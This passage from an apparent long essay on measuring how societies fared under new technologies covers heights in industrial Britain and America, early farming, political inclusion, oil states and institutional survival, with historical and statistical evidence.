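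Voth and Leunig re-examined estimates that British men born in the early 1740s were about 65 inches tall, those born in the early 1820s about 68 inches, and those born in the late 1840s under 66 inches. Historians dispute the size and timing of the fall, but if these figures are roughly right, heights rose through much of Engels' pause and fell once wages had begun to grow.

### American heights before the Civil War

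Income and height also diverged in the United States, where the pattern is better documented. Average income grew by 60% between 1820 and 1860. In Steckel's series, the average height of native-born men fell from 173.5 centimetres for those born in 1830 to 170.6 for those born in 1860. It recovered slightly for those born in 1870, then fell to its lowest point, 169.1, for those born in 1890. Average height did not return to its 1830 level until the generation born around 1930.

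Food is one likely cause. Komlos and A'Hearn (2019), in *Clarifications of a Puzzle*, report that the price of farm products rose 120% relative to other goods in the decades before the Civil War, and that wages bought about 13% less food than in the late 1820s. They cite estimates that the country's output of calories fell by 11% and of protein by 18% in the 1840s alone, presumably per person. Richer families could afford the higher prices, and their heights did not fall. Steckel adds disease, which canals, steamboats and railways carried to previously isolated places. This links the harm to a technology more directly than the evidence on British towns does, because the transport that opened up markets also spread infection. Scarlet fever also reached American ports in the 1830s, but it is not clear that it stunted the survivors, since French and Swedish conscripts grew taller over the century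 despite a similar rise in child deaths.

But the men in the records may not have been typical. Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, point out that the American army consisted mostly of volunteers. Taller men tend to earn more, so as civilian jobs improve, they have more reason to stay out of the army. In a group of 100 men, half of them 170 centimetres tall and half 176, the average height is 173. If the army recruits 30 of the shorter men and 10 of the taller ones, its records will show an average of 171.5, even though no one's height has changed. Prison records have a similar bias, because men with good prospects have less reason to turn to crime.

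Several findings support this objection. In France, Italy and the Netherlands, where the army measured nearly all young men whether or not they went on to serve, heights show no large and lasting fall. Bodenhorn and colleagues combined 21 North American samples covering more than 230,000 people and found that average height fell by only about 0.2 centimetres between 1830 and 1890. They also tested for selection. Men born in 1838 had finished growing by 1861, so if selection had not changed, those who joined the Union Army in 1861 would have been as tall, on average, as those who joined in 1864. Their average heights differed, which means that the army was attracting different kinds of men as the war went on.

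Komlos and A'Hearn accept that recruits became about 2 centimetres shorter during the war, and note that an army statistician had remarked on this in 1869. But they argue that a bias shared by everyone who enlisted at the same time cannot make the younger men in that group shorter than the older ones. They therefore looked at 6,401 recruits from three 90-day periods, each too short for the job market to change much. In each period, the men born last were 0.4 to 0.8 inches shorter than those born in 1831. The result could still be false if the army attracted tall men of 30 and short men of 23. But the older recruits were poorer relative to civilians their age. Recruits aged 30 had 45% of the wealth of civilians that age, compared with about 60% for those aged 23, so the true fall in height was probably larger than measured.

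They also object to the choice of the 21 samples. Ten of them cover groups whose heights nobody expected to fall, such as slaves, the rich and Canadians, and without these the average fall roughly doubles, to 0.45 centimetres. Measuring from 1825 to 1890 also mixes the decades of decline with later ones when food became plentiful again. This is a dispute about which years to measure, like the one over whether to judge British wages in 1840 or 1900.

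Zimran (2018), in *Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States*, tried to measure the bias directly by tracing soldiers to their households in earlier censuses, modelling who enlisted, and using the result to estimate the height of the whole population. This required a variable that affected whether men enlisted but not how tall they were, and Zimran used each county's vote for Abraham Lincoln in 1860. The correction reduced the estimated fall in height between men born in 1832 and men born in 1860 from 1.29 inches to 0.64 inches (1.6 centimetres). Most of the bias came from combining records of wartime volunteers with those of the peacetime army that followed, which drew on poorer men.

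So Bodenhorn and colleagues were right that selection distorts the standard height series, and it seems to account for about half of the fall. The rest looks real, and the evidence on food supports this. Steckel found that in eight industrial countries each extra year of life expectancy went with 0.33 centimetres of adult height. At that rate, the remaining 1.6 centimetres would correspond to about five years of life, though eight countries are a weak basis for a conversion. Family histories also suggest that American adults died younger in the middle of the century. For about a generation, then, the country grew richer while its ordinary citizens grew up in worse health.

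### The first farmers

The measures give more sharply different results for farming than for steam. Populations grew when people took up farming, so it succeeded by Hume's measure, but farmers' skeletons are generally smaller than those of the hunter-gatherers before them. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a review that found declining stature in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some regions people stayed the same height or grew taller, and several of the more complicated cases involve wet rice, which requires hard labour but yields more food.

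In Europe, part of the drop in height reflects ancestry rather than health. Farming spread there largely with migrants from the Near East, and ancient DNA in *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) indicates that European hunter-gatherers carried genes for greater height. Anyone comparing only bones would mistake this effect of ancestry for a difference in health.

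Marciniak and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, dealt with this by comparing actual height, estimated from the long bones, with height predicted from DNA in the same skeletons. Their sample was 167 people who lived in Europe between 38,000 and 2,400 years ago. Relative to their genes, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were 3.8 centimetres shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them. By the same measure, people were 1.95 centimetres taller than in the Neolithic by the Copper Age, 2.70 by the Bronze Age and 3.27 by the Iron Age, which was still slightly below the level before farming. When Marciniak and colleagues also allowed for overall ancestry, the Neolithic gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, and a gap that large would turn up by chance about 12% of the time if there were no real difference. With only 167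 skeletons, the result is no more than suggestive. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and also found stunted growth, followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

Archaeologists call the population growth that came with farming the Neolithic demographic transition, and they attribute it largely to more frequent births. A population can grow this way even as its health gets worse. In a hypothetical population where women have a child every four years for 20 years and 40% of children survive to adulthood, each woman raises two adults and the population stays level. If women instead have a child every three years and survival drops to 36%, each raises an average of 2.4 adults, and the population grows by 20% a generation, or about sixfold in ten generations.

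*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023), a study of the central Mediterranean, found this combination of smaller bodies, shorter gaps between births and a growing population. It also raises the possibility that small bodies were not simply a sign of poor health, because early farmers may have put energy into having children instead of into growth. That could count as successful adaptation in an evolutionary sense, though it is not what people usually mean when they say a society coped.

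Newer studies search ancient DNA for the diseases themselves. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* (2025) reports a search for traces of microbes in the remains of 1,313 people spanning 37,000 years. Diseases that pass from animals to humans appear only from about 6,500 years ago and peak about 5,000 years ago, when herding had become widespread. A 2026 review, *Paleopathology Meets Public Health*, treats this as direct evidence for the old theory that farming made people sicker. The dates fit livestock better than crops, though. People in the Near East had been farming for several thousand years by then, so these infections are unlikely to explain why the first farmers were short, unless earlier traces have decayed. The review mentions an 8,000-year-old sheep with brucellosis, which humans can catch, so some animal diseases were circulating before they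 show up in human remains.

The evidence suggests that farming fed many more people but left most of them in somewhat worse health for a very long time. The population growth is well established. The loss of height is fairly well established in Europe, but it was a few centimetres, and nobody can say with confidence how many years of life people lost.

### Where long lives come from

Life expectancy can rise for reasons largely unrelated to the technology being judged. In China, by Steckel's figures, it rose from 24 years in 1900 to 41 in 1950, while income per head fell from $552 in 1913 to $439 in 1950 (in 1990 dollars). Steckel observes that many public health measures are cheap, so poor countries have found it easier to lengthen lives than to become rich. In the United States, the largest gain came between 1900 and 1950, when life expectancy rose from 47.8 to 68.2 years. Much of that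 gain came from clean water, sewage treatment, better diets and vaccines, before antibiotics were widely available. Industry contributed by helping to pay for water and sewage systems. But the idea that germs cause disease came from laboratories, and a country could use it without having industrialized. Health can also worsen for unrelated reasons, as scarlet fever shows, when a microbe changes and people blame a nearby technology.

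Measures of health also do not show who makes the decisions. Komlos and A'Hearn leave American slaves out of the puzzle of falling heights because slaveowners, who profited from strong workers, kept them fed while free people were eating less. But slave children were severely malnourished, and began to grow quickly only as teenagers, around the age when they became useful in the fields. A historian with only adult heights might conclude that slaves came through these decades better than free labourers.

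## Political inclusion

Adult slaves in the American South grew nearly as tall as free men, but they could not vote, testify in court against a white person, or stop an owner from selling their children. Measures of income and health leave this out, so political inclusion needs its own measure.

### The right to vote and the power to change policy

Formal inclusion is the share of adults who may legally vote. Historians can estimate it from election laws, censuses and registers. Effective inclusion is how much people's wishes change policy, and it is much harder to observe. If a government adopts 30% of the proposals that most citizens support and 30% of those that most oppose, public opinion makes no difference, even if every adult can vote. If it adopts 60% of the popular proposals and 10% of the unpopular ones, policy at least moves with opinion.

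In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared what Americans wanted with what their government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. After they controlled for the preferences of well-off people and interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect on policy. But average and well-off Americans mostly wanted the same things (the correlation was 0.78), so average citizens often got their way, and it is hard to separate one group's influence from the other's. People can also get the policies they want from a ruler who would have chosen those policies anyway, which would count as good government but not as inclusion.

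Most past transitions happened before opinion polls existed, so researchers need a proxy for political inclusion. For example, they can look at whether governments spent more on schools after the poor got the vote, or ask experts on each country to rate how its politics worked.

### How the V-Dem index works

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, uses expert ratings on a large scale. Its electoral democracy index follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's idea of "polyarchy", a list of the conditions a large country needs if its government is to answer to its citizens. The index has five components, each scored from 0 to 1:

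- E: whether voters choose the officials who govern, directly or through a legislature
- F: whether elections are free and fair
- A: whether people can form parties and other associations
- S: the share of adult citizens with the legal right to vote
- X: whether people can speak freely and get information from independent sources

Our World in Data's *Electoral democracy index* (2023) reproduces the formula that combines them:

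index = ½ × (E × F × A × S × X) + ½ × (E/8 + F/4 + A/4 + S/8 + X/4)

The first half multiplies the components, so a zero on any of them makes that half zero. The second half is a weighted average, so a country still scores for the components it has. S is based on the law, but much of the rest depends on the judgement of experts, about five per indicator on average. A statistical model described in V-Dem's methodology combines their ratings into a single score for each country and year, adjusting for how harshly each expert rates.

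If only 5% of adults in a country may vote but it scores 1 on everything else, the product is 0.05, the average is 0.88, and the index is 0.47. If a dictatorship lets every adult vote and its officials are elected on paper, S and E are both 1, but if the other three components score 0.1, its index is only 0.16. Extending the vote from 5% of adults to all of them would raise the first country's index from 0.47 to 1, but the same change would add only 0.06 to the dictatorship's. The formula therefore gives little weight to formal inclusion unless elections are also free.

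No component of the index measures whether policy follows voters' wishes. A country with free elections and a free press could score close to 1 even if its elected officials had little influence over what the state did. The next chapter discusses this possibility, in which institutions keep their form but lose their power. The index is still a proxy because it measures conditions that make effective inclusion likely, rather than effective inclusion itself.

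### Growth without a wider say

Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794. It removed the seeds from short-staple cotton, which grew well across the inland South but took so long to clean by hand that few planters had raised it. The table shows official estimates of American cotton output alongside census counts of enslaved people.

| Year | Cotton (500-pound bales) | Enslaved people | Share of US population |
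|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,000 | 698,000 | 18% |
| 1800 | 73,000 | 894,000 | 17% |
| 1820 | 335,000 | 1,538,000 | 16% |
| 1840 | 1,348,000 | 2,487,000 | 15% |
| 1860 | 3,841,000 | 3,954,000 | 13% |

Cotton became the country's leading export, and the number of people in slavery rose nearly sixfold. Their share of the population fell because the free population grew even faster, so the two measures could support opposite conclusions. Over the same decades, most states dropped their property requirements for voting, which widened formal inclusion among white men. Several states, including North Carolina and Pennsylvania, meanwhile took the vote away from free black men. Under the Constitution, three-fifths of the slaves counted toward a state's seats in the House of Representatives. In 1860 this added the equivalent of 2.4 million people to the slave states' count, which increased the political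 power of slaveholders.

The cotton gin made slave labour profitable over a much larger area, and owners and traders moved roughly a million enslaved people from the older states to the cotton frontier. Slavery existed before the gin, and the enslaved population would have grown to some extent without it because births exceeded deaths. The expansion also depended on demand from British mills. Northern states were gradually abolishing slavery in the same period. It is impossible to know whether the South would have followed without cotton, but the crop gave slaveowners a strong reason to keep slavery. Slavery ended through a civil war. Black men gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870, yet in 1964 fewer than 7% of black adults in Mississippi were registered, because officials used literacy tests, taxes and threats to stop them registering.

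The Soviet Union industrialised under a government that claimed to rule for its workers. Output per head rose by more than half between 1928 and 1940, by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates. To pay for the factories, the state forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain, and about 5.5 to 8 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Life expectancy fell below 20 years in 1933 but then recovered, and vaccines, antibiotics and basic medical care helped raise it from about 44 years in the mid-1920s to nearly 69 by the late 1950s. Comparing only the mid-1920s with the late 1950s would leave out the famine and show a great success in both output and health.

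Formal inclusion also rose. The Soviet constitution of 1936 gave every adult an equal vote and a secret ballot, including priests and former traders, whom earlier rules had excluded. Turnout in the election of December 1937 was officially about 97%. But each ballot listed only one candidate, so the vote gave citizens no means of stopping the grain seizures or the terror, in which the security police shot some 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Economic growth does not justify collectivisation either, if Robert Allen is right that the country could have industrialised almost as fast without it. His evidence is a simulation, so it depends on assumptions about how peasants and planners would have behaved.

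### How Britain widened the vote

In Britain, unlike the South or the Soviet Union, both parts of political inclusion eventually grew along with output. Before 1832, however, at most 3% of the English population could vote, and Liverpool was the only big new industrial town outside London with its own members of Parliament.

| Reform | Main change | Approximate electorate |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Better-off householders in towns, larger tenants in the counties | From 344,000–450,000 to 620,000–800,000 (England) |
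| 1867 | Many urban workers | From 1.4 million to 2.5 million |
| 1884 | Many rural workers | Doubled again |
| 1918 | Nearly all men, and most women over 30 | From 8 million to 21 million |
| 1928 | Women on the same terms as men | Nearly all adults |

The first reform came as real wages were starting to grow, and the last came 159 years after Watt's patent. Effective inclusion lagged behind these reforms. After 1832 there were still 123 constituencies with fewer than 1,000 voters, where a patron could often decide the result. Voting was public until 1872, so a landlord could see how his tenants had voted.

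People who already had political power had to pass each reform, knowing that poorer voters might tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to make a promise of continued payments to the poor believable. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. In any year, there is a probability q that the poor could overthrow the government; otherwise they are too disorganised to revolt. The rich can respond to the threat by paying the poor off, but everyone knows the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable because they then control taxes in quiet years too.

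An example with invented numbers shows when the payments are enough. Suppose a poor family earns 50 a year, a further 20 is the most that taxes on the rich could give it, and a revolution would leave it with 60 a year, since fighting destroys property. Under democracy the family gets 70 every year. Under continued rule by the rich it gets 70 in dangerous years and 50 in quiet ones. If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the payments are worth the same to the family, starting from a dangerous year, as a steady income of:

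70 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 20

If q is 0.1, this comes to 53.8, which is less than 60, so the poor would revolt unless they got the vote. If q is 0.6, it comes to 62.8, and the rich can keep power by paying. The dividing line is at q = 0.44. So a well-organised working class that often threatens revolt is less likely to get the vote, because the frequent threat makes the promise of payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, with the strongest socialist party in Europe, got social insurance before it got democracy.

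For Britain, Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, as saying he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". They also consider whether Enlightenment ideas or party rivalry could explain the reforms. Enlightenment ideas had circulated for decades beforehand, and do not explain why Germany and Sweden reformed so much later than France. Party rivalry seems a better explanation for the 1867 reform, when the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli passed a bill more generous than the one his party had just defeated. But the bill enlarged the electorate by 145% in the towns, where his opponents were strong, and by only 45% in the counties, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson do attribute women's suffrage mostly to changing values.

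Government did more for poorer people after 1867. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. This suggests that the new voters had some effect on policy, though Germany's social insurance shows that governments sometimes help poorer people without sharing power.

The 1832 reform fits the model poorly because the people who could have revolted were mostly labourers, who did not get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that, in their model, a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters does not commit the rich to anything. They suggest adding a middle class to explain gradual reform. On that reading, the 1832 reform placated the people who might otherwise have led a revolt by giving them the vote.

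### The Swing riots

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether fear of revolt produced votes for the 1832 reform. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks, extorted money and smashed the threshing machines that took away their winter work. They signed threatening letters as the imaginary "Captain Swing". The riots fell between two general elections. Shortly before the second, in 1831, the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. That election was in effect a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

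Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared the share of seats that reformers won in 1831 in constituencies with many and few nearby riots, controlling for earlier election results, patronage, occupations and population. Each additional nearby riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the reformers' share. Across England, that share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, but multiplying 0.47 points by an average of 9.5 riots gives 4.5 of the 13.7 points, or about a third.

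Several checks count against the possibility that rioters were simply more active in places already turning towards reform. The same riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before nearly all of them. Riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no significant effect, so voters seem to have reacted to violence they knew at first hand. The riots spread along the roads from the village of Sevenoaks in Kent, so Aidt and Franck used each constituency's travelling distance from Sevenoaks to predict how many riots it would have. That distance could not depend on how people there would later vote. This method gave larger effects than the simple comparison, large enough to account for the whole rise. It could still mislead if something else pushed south-eastern voters towards reform that winter, though controls for farming region and links to London did not remove the result.

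This is good evidence that violence made existing voters more willing to share power, but their reluctance was only one of the obstacles the bill faced. The House of Lords rejected the bill later in 1831, and it passed in 1832 after further unrest in the towns. Fear was probably not the only motive, since Aidt and Franck's *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* found that the reform also had some popular support. The rioters gained little, as most farm labourers waited until 1884 for the vote. Courts hanged 19 of the rioters and transported about 500 to Australia.

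### Whether rulers share power with the people they need

Rulers might also share power because they depend on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues say that states have needed citizens to run the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and serve in the military. They follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. The claim differs from Acemoglu and Robinson's because people who never riot can still refuse to enlist or pay taxes.

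Military service is the part of this claim most closely tied to technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry food and ammunition as well as men, and states could then put 10% of their population in uniform. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war, and shrank after about 1970, when missiles could hit distant targets accurately. The French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army, had no clear effect on army size across the thirteen countries.

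Countries with more railway mobilised more of their people. Onorato and colleagues argue that the railways caused the large armies, since governments rarely laid extra track because they expected a war. They are less sure that missiles caused the later decline in army size. Their study does not test whether large armies led to wider voting rights, and the evidence for that is mixed. Britain passed its first three electoral reforms before it introduced conscription in 1916, and Russia under the tsars conscripted millions of men but gave them almost no say in government. However, the British act of 1918 let men who had served in the war vote at 19 instead of 21, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting men of that age for Vietnam. Both countries later ended conscription without taking the vote away from anyone as a result. They still needed their citizens'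 work and taxes, however, so this does not show what happens when a state needs neither those nor military service.

The earliest evidence on taxes points the other way. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that the kind of crop people grew mattered more to the rise of the first states than the usual explanation, a farming surplus that could feed rulers and soldiers. Cereals ripen at a known time and people store them for months, so a tax collector can find them and carry them off. Many roots and tubers can stay in the ground until a family needs them, and they rot soon after harvest. Using several data sets that span thousands of years, they found that growing cereals led to more hierarchy, while more productive land had no similar effect. In a University of Warwick announcement, Mayshar calls highly productive roots and tubers "a curse of plenty" because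 they prevented states from emerging.

The rulers of grain states depended on their farmers for nearly everything but gave them no say, and slaveowners depended just as heavily on their slaves. After the Black Death made labour scarce, many peasants in western Europe won their freedom, while lords in much of eastern Europe tied theirs to the land more tightly. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar proposed that scarce labour encourages serfdom, because landowners gain more from forcing workers to stay when free workers would be expensive to hire.

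All these cases fit a narrower version of the claim, in which a ruler's dependence on people gives them power only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. A skilled worker can strike and a merchant can move his money abroad, but a farmer cannot easily hide a field of wheat. If this is right, a ruler's need for people is one of several conditions for inclusion. Losing it would still be serious, because people cannot bargain by withholding something the ruler no longer needs.

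### Oil and democracy

Oil states are the closest we have to a test of what happens when governments stop needing their people's taxes. Political scientists call a state that relies on income such as oil revenue, rather than taxes, a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues use these states to illustrate their forecast for AI, so the forecast depends partly on evidence about oil that has long been disputed.

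The political scientist Michael Ross began the statistical debate in that dispute with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income, religion and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. Oil money may also bring growth without the education and specialised work that elsewhere help people to organise.

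In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil countries may differ from others in ways that such controls miss. For example, weakness might lead a state both to pump a lot of oil and to remain a dictatorship, without either causing the other. They compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800, and found no sign that countries became less democratic as their oil income grew.

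Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that the result depended on the period. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, so more than a century of the data could show little about oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and the money began to reach rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so more than twice as often as those with it, and about five times as often as countries producing at least $500 of oil per person.

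Andersen and Ross also rejected an inference that Haber and Menaldo drew from the fact that most of 53 resource-rich countries had grown more democratic over time. Countries without oil had moved further towards democracy in the same years, so the oil states had fallen behind. The dispute, like the one over British wages, was about which period to study and what to use as a comparison.

Newer work mostly supports an effect of oil on democracy. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, the rock formations where oil can form, to predict how much oil countries produce, because politics cannot have caused the geology. The estimates indicate that oil makes countries richer and less democratic, so wealth and political inclusion move in opposite directions. This fits evidence from 36 countries that passed their peak year of oil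 production, where governments on average became more accountable as production declined.

The comparison still calls for caution, because six of the eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960 lie on the Persian Gulf, and something else about that region might explain part of the gap. Some of them may also exist as separate states only because of oil. PoliSciData's *Correcting the Resource Curse* summarises an argument that this distorts the comparison, since similar places without oil did not survive as countries and so are missing from the data. Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* reports that scholars still disagree about whether there is a general "political resource curse", but finds substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* examines Guyana,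 which recently found a great deal of oil, and concludes that its politics have not changed as the theory predicts.

The best-supported finding is that since about 1980 oil income in government hands has helped dictatorships last. The forecast for AI also concerns established democracies becoming less democratic, and the evidence that oil has this effect is much thinner. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while living largely on oil before its democracy broke down. Norway found oil in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world, but it saves most of its oil revenue and taxes its people heavily, so its case doesn't show whether a government that didn't need its citizens' taxes would still answer to them.

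## Survival of institutions

People often treat the survival of institutions as a sign that a society has coped with a new technology, but an institution can survive while its powers change. Norway's parliament was 155 years old when the country found oil in 1969, and it has controlled the budget ever since. By the standard of survival, Britain also coped well with steam, since Parliament, the common law and the monarchy all outlasted it. But the monarch lost power over that period. George III could choose his ministers in 1760, while Queen Victoria in 1900 had to accept whichever ones the House of Commons would support.

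### Name, rules and function

An institution survives in name if people still treat it as the same body, in rules if its procedures and legal powers stay the same, and in function if it still does the work it used to do. These often occur together, so historians usually don't need to say which one they mean.

An institution can survive formally after losing most of its actual power, as the Roman Senate did. After Augustus won the civil wars and became the first emperor in 27 BC, the Senate continued to meet, debate and vote, and its legal powers grew. Under the Republic, its decrees had formally been advice to magistrates, who nearly always followed it, but under the emperors they became binding law. The Senate also took over the election of magistrates from the popular assemblies. Augustus claimed to have handed the state back to the Senate and people, and to have no more legal power than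 his colleagues in office.

But Augustus commanded most of the army, and a small committee he set up prepared the Senate's business. Tacitus, a senator who wrote about a century later, described him as taking over "the functions of the Senate, the magistrates, and the laws". Cassius Dio, in *Roman History*, noted that nearly all the old offices still existed in the third century, but thought monarchy was the truest name for the system, whatever titles the emperors avoided. Both men belonged to the class that had lost power and had reason to regret it, but few modern historians dispute their main point. The Senate still gave its members prestige and supplied many of the empire's governors, but it no longer decided on war or peace against the emperor's wishes.

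The Senate survived in name for at least another six centuries in the West, but it lost its power to decide within a generation.

### The chance that a state ends

Most attempts to measure survival on a large scale count how long states last. Researchers borrow a method from medicine called survival analysis. Its central quantity is the hazard, which is the chance that a state that has lasted until now will end in the coming year. If 200 states reach the age of 150 and two of them end before they reach 151, the hazard at 150 is 1%. The chance of lasting t years comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each year:

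chance of lasting t years = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

If a state has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, regardless of its age, states last 200 years on average, and about 37% of them pass that age. A 200-year-old state is then as likely to survive the next year as a new one. In contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, as Washington State University notes in its announcement of the largest study of states.

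Before 2023, it was unclear whether a state's risk of ending rises with its age. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes earlier work by Samuel Arbesman on 42 ancient empires, which found that the risk stayed constant. In 2023 the ecologist Marten Scheffer, with Luke Kemp and others, repeated the analysis on two larger samples. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that one sample had 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, from Kemp's database, and the other had 291 from a separate databank called Seshat. In both samples, the risk rose over roughly the first two centuries of a state's life and then stayed about level.

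The early rise could partly reflect which states got into the records. A kingdom that fell after five years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia of empires, and if such kingdoms are missing, young states will look safer than they were. The levelling off in the data could also hide continued ageing, because fragile states tend to fall first and leave a safer group behind. Suppose that half of all states have a constant hazard of 1% a year and the other half a constant hazard of 0.2%. The average hazard starts at 0.6%. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is 0.33%, although no state has become safer.

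A larger problem is deciding what counts as an end. Kemp's dates mark significant changes in a state's form, function or sovereignty, and he warns that these vary in kind. Some states lost their government and much of their population, while in China a new dynasty often took over a working administration. Rome's change from Republic to Empire also counts as an end, even though the Senate continued to meet. The study therefore measures how often the way a state was ruled, or who ruled it, changed significantly, which an ordinary subject may not have considered the end of the state. Kemp also left out 30 cases because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain, including Venice and the Papal States, which each lasted about a thousand years.

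The study's method gives a useful baseline, although the study did not test how states responded to new technologies. With a hazard of 0.5% a year, 26% of states would end within any 60-year period, with or without a new technology. A kingdom's fall within 60 years of adopting gunpowder would therefore, by itself, be weak evidence that gunpowder brought it down. Survival would also be weak evidence that the kingdom had handled gunpowder well, since 74% of states would have survived anyway. A historian would need to compare many states that encountered a technology with similar states that did not.

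Even then, the results might not apply to industrial societies. Scheffer said in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) that the team left out states founded more recently partly because many still exist, and partly because modern states behave in fundamentally different ways. The second reason is more serious, because survival analysis can handle cases that have not ended yet.

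### How institutions change while they persist

Political scientists have studied how institutions change without formally ending. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* distinguishes four kinds of change.

| Kind of change | What happens to the old rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace them | Markets gradually take over from state planning in China |
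| Layering | They stay, but lawmakers add new ones | A school system starts to offer vouchers alongside its neighbourhood schools |
| Drift | They stay, but circumstances change their effect | Japan keeps its old electoral districts while voters move to the cities, so rural votes count for more |
| Conversion | They stay, but people use them for a new purpose | The YMCA turns from a religious mission into a community organisation |

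Checking only whether the old rules are still in force would reveal displacement but miss the other kinds of change. Drift is the hardest to see because nobody has to do anything. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) gives the example of a minimum wage that does not rise automatically with prices. If the law sets it at $10 an hour and prices rise by 3% a year, after ten years it buys what $7.44 bought at the start. Opponents can cut its purchasing power by about a quarter without a vote if they can block any increase.

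American social policy is the best-known case. In the 1990s the political scientist Paul Pierson concluded that the welfare state had survived the Reagan years largely intact because its programmes were popular and hard to repeal. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted that most of the programmes had survived but asked how well they still protected people. Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. Throughout this period the government kept subsidising this insurance through the tax system and changed its regulation of private health plans relatively little.

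One cause was a little-noticed clause in a 1974 pension law that exempted employers from state insurance rules if they paid their workers' medical bills directly instead of buying insurance. Large firms did this and no longer shared risks with other firms. Other firms were too small to do the same, and insurers had more reason to turn away people who were likely to be ill. To keep the exemption, large employers only had to stop Congress from changing the clause, which was much easier than passing a new law.

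Hacker also found layering. Conservatives who could not abolish Social Security created tax breaks for private retirement accounts to compete with it. He counted employers' restructuring of tax-subsidised benefits as conversion, because the law let employers use those benefits for almost any purpose.

Pierson and Hacker disagreed mainly about what had to survive. Pierson looked for cuts and reforms to public programmes, while Hacker looked at how much risk families had to bear alone. Hacker's measure is closer to what the programmes were for, but it is more open to dispute. Medical costs rose much faster than typical wages, so keeping the same protection would have meant spending far more, which a voter could reasonably have opposed. Hacker warns against assuming that a welfare state should adjust automatically to every new risk. Anyone who judges an institution by its function has to say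 what that function is, and the institution's founders may have disagreed about it.

Drift can also be reversed. Galvin and Hacker followed four areas of American policy and found that drift eventually led to major new laws in health care and welfare, but had not done so in labour law or disability insurance. The health law, the Affordable Care Act, passed in 2010, 36 years after the pension law.

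### Japan after 1868

Institutions can survive without doing their work, and a society can do well after destroying them. Japan is the clearest case. Until 1868, the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed the country with some 260 lords, who each had their own domain, taxes and soldiers. About one person in twenty belonged to a samurai family, and samurai had hereditary stipends and the right to wear two swords.

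The men who overthrew the shogun in 1868 were mostly samurai, and within a decade they had abolished nearly all of this. They replaced the domains with prefectures in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873, which ended the samurai's monopoly on arms. In 1876 they banned the wearing of swords and converted the stipends, which took up about a third of government spending, into bonds worth much less. A large samurai revolt followed in 1877, and a conscript army defeated it.

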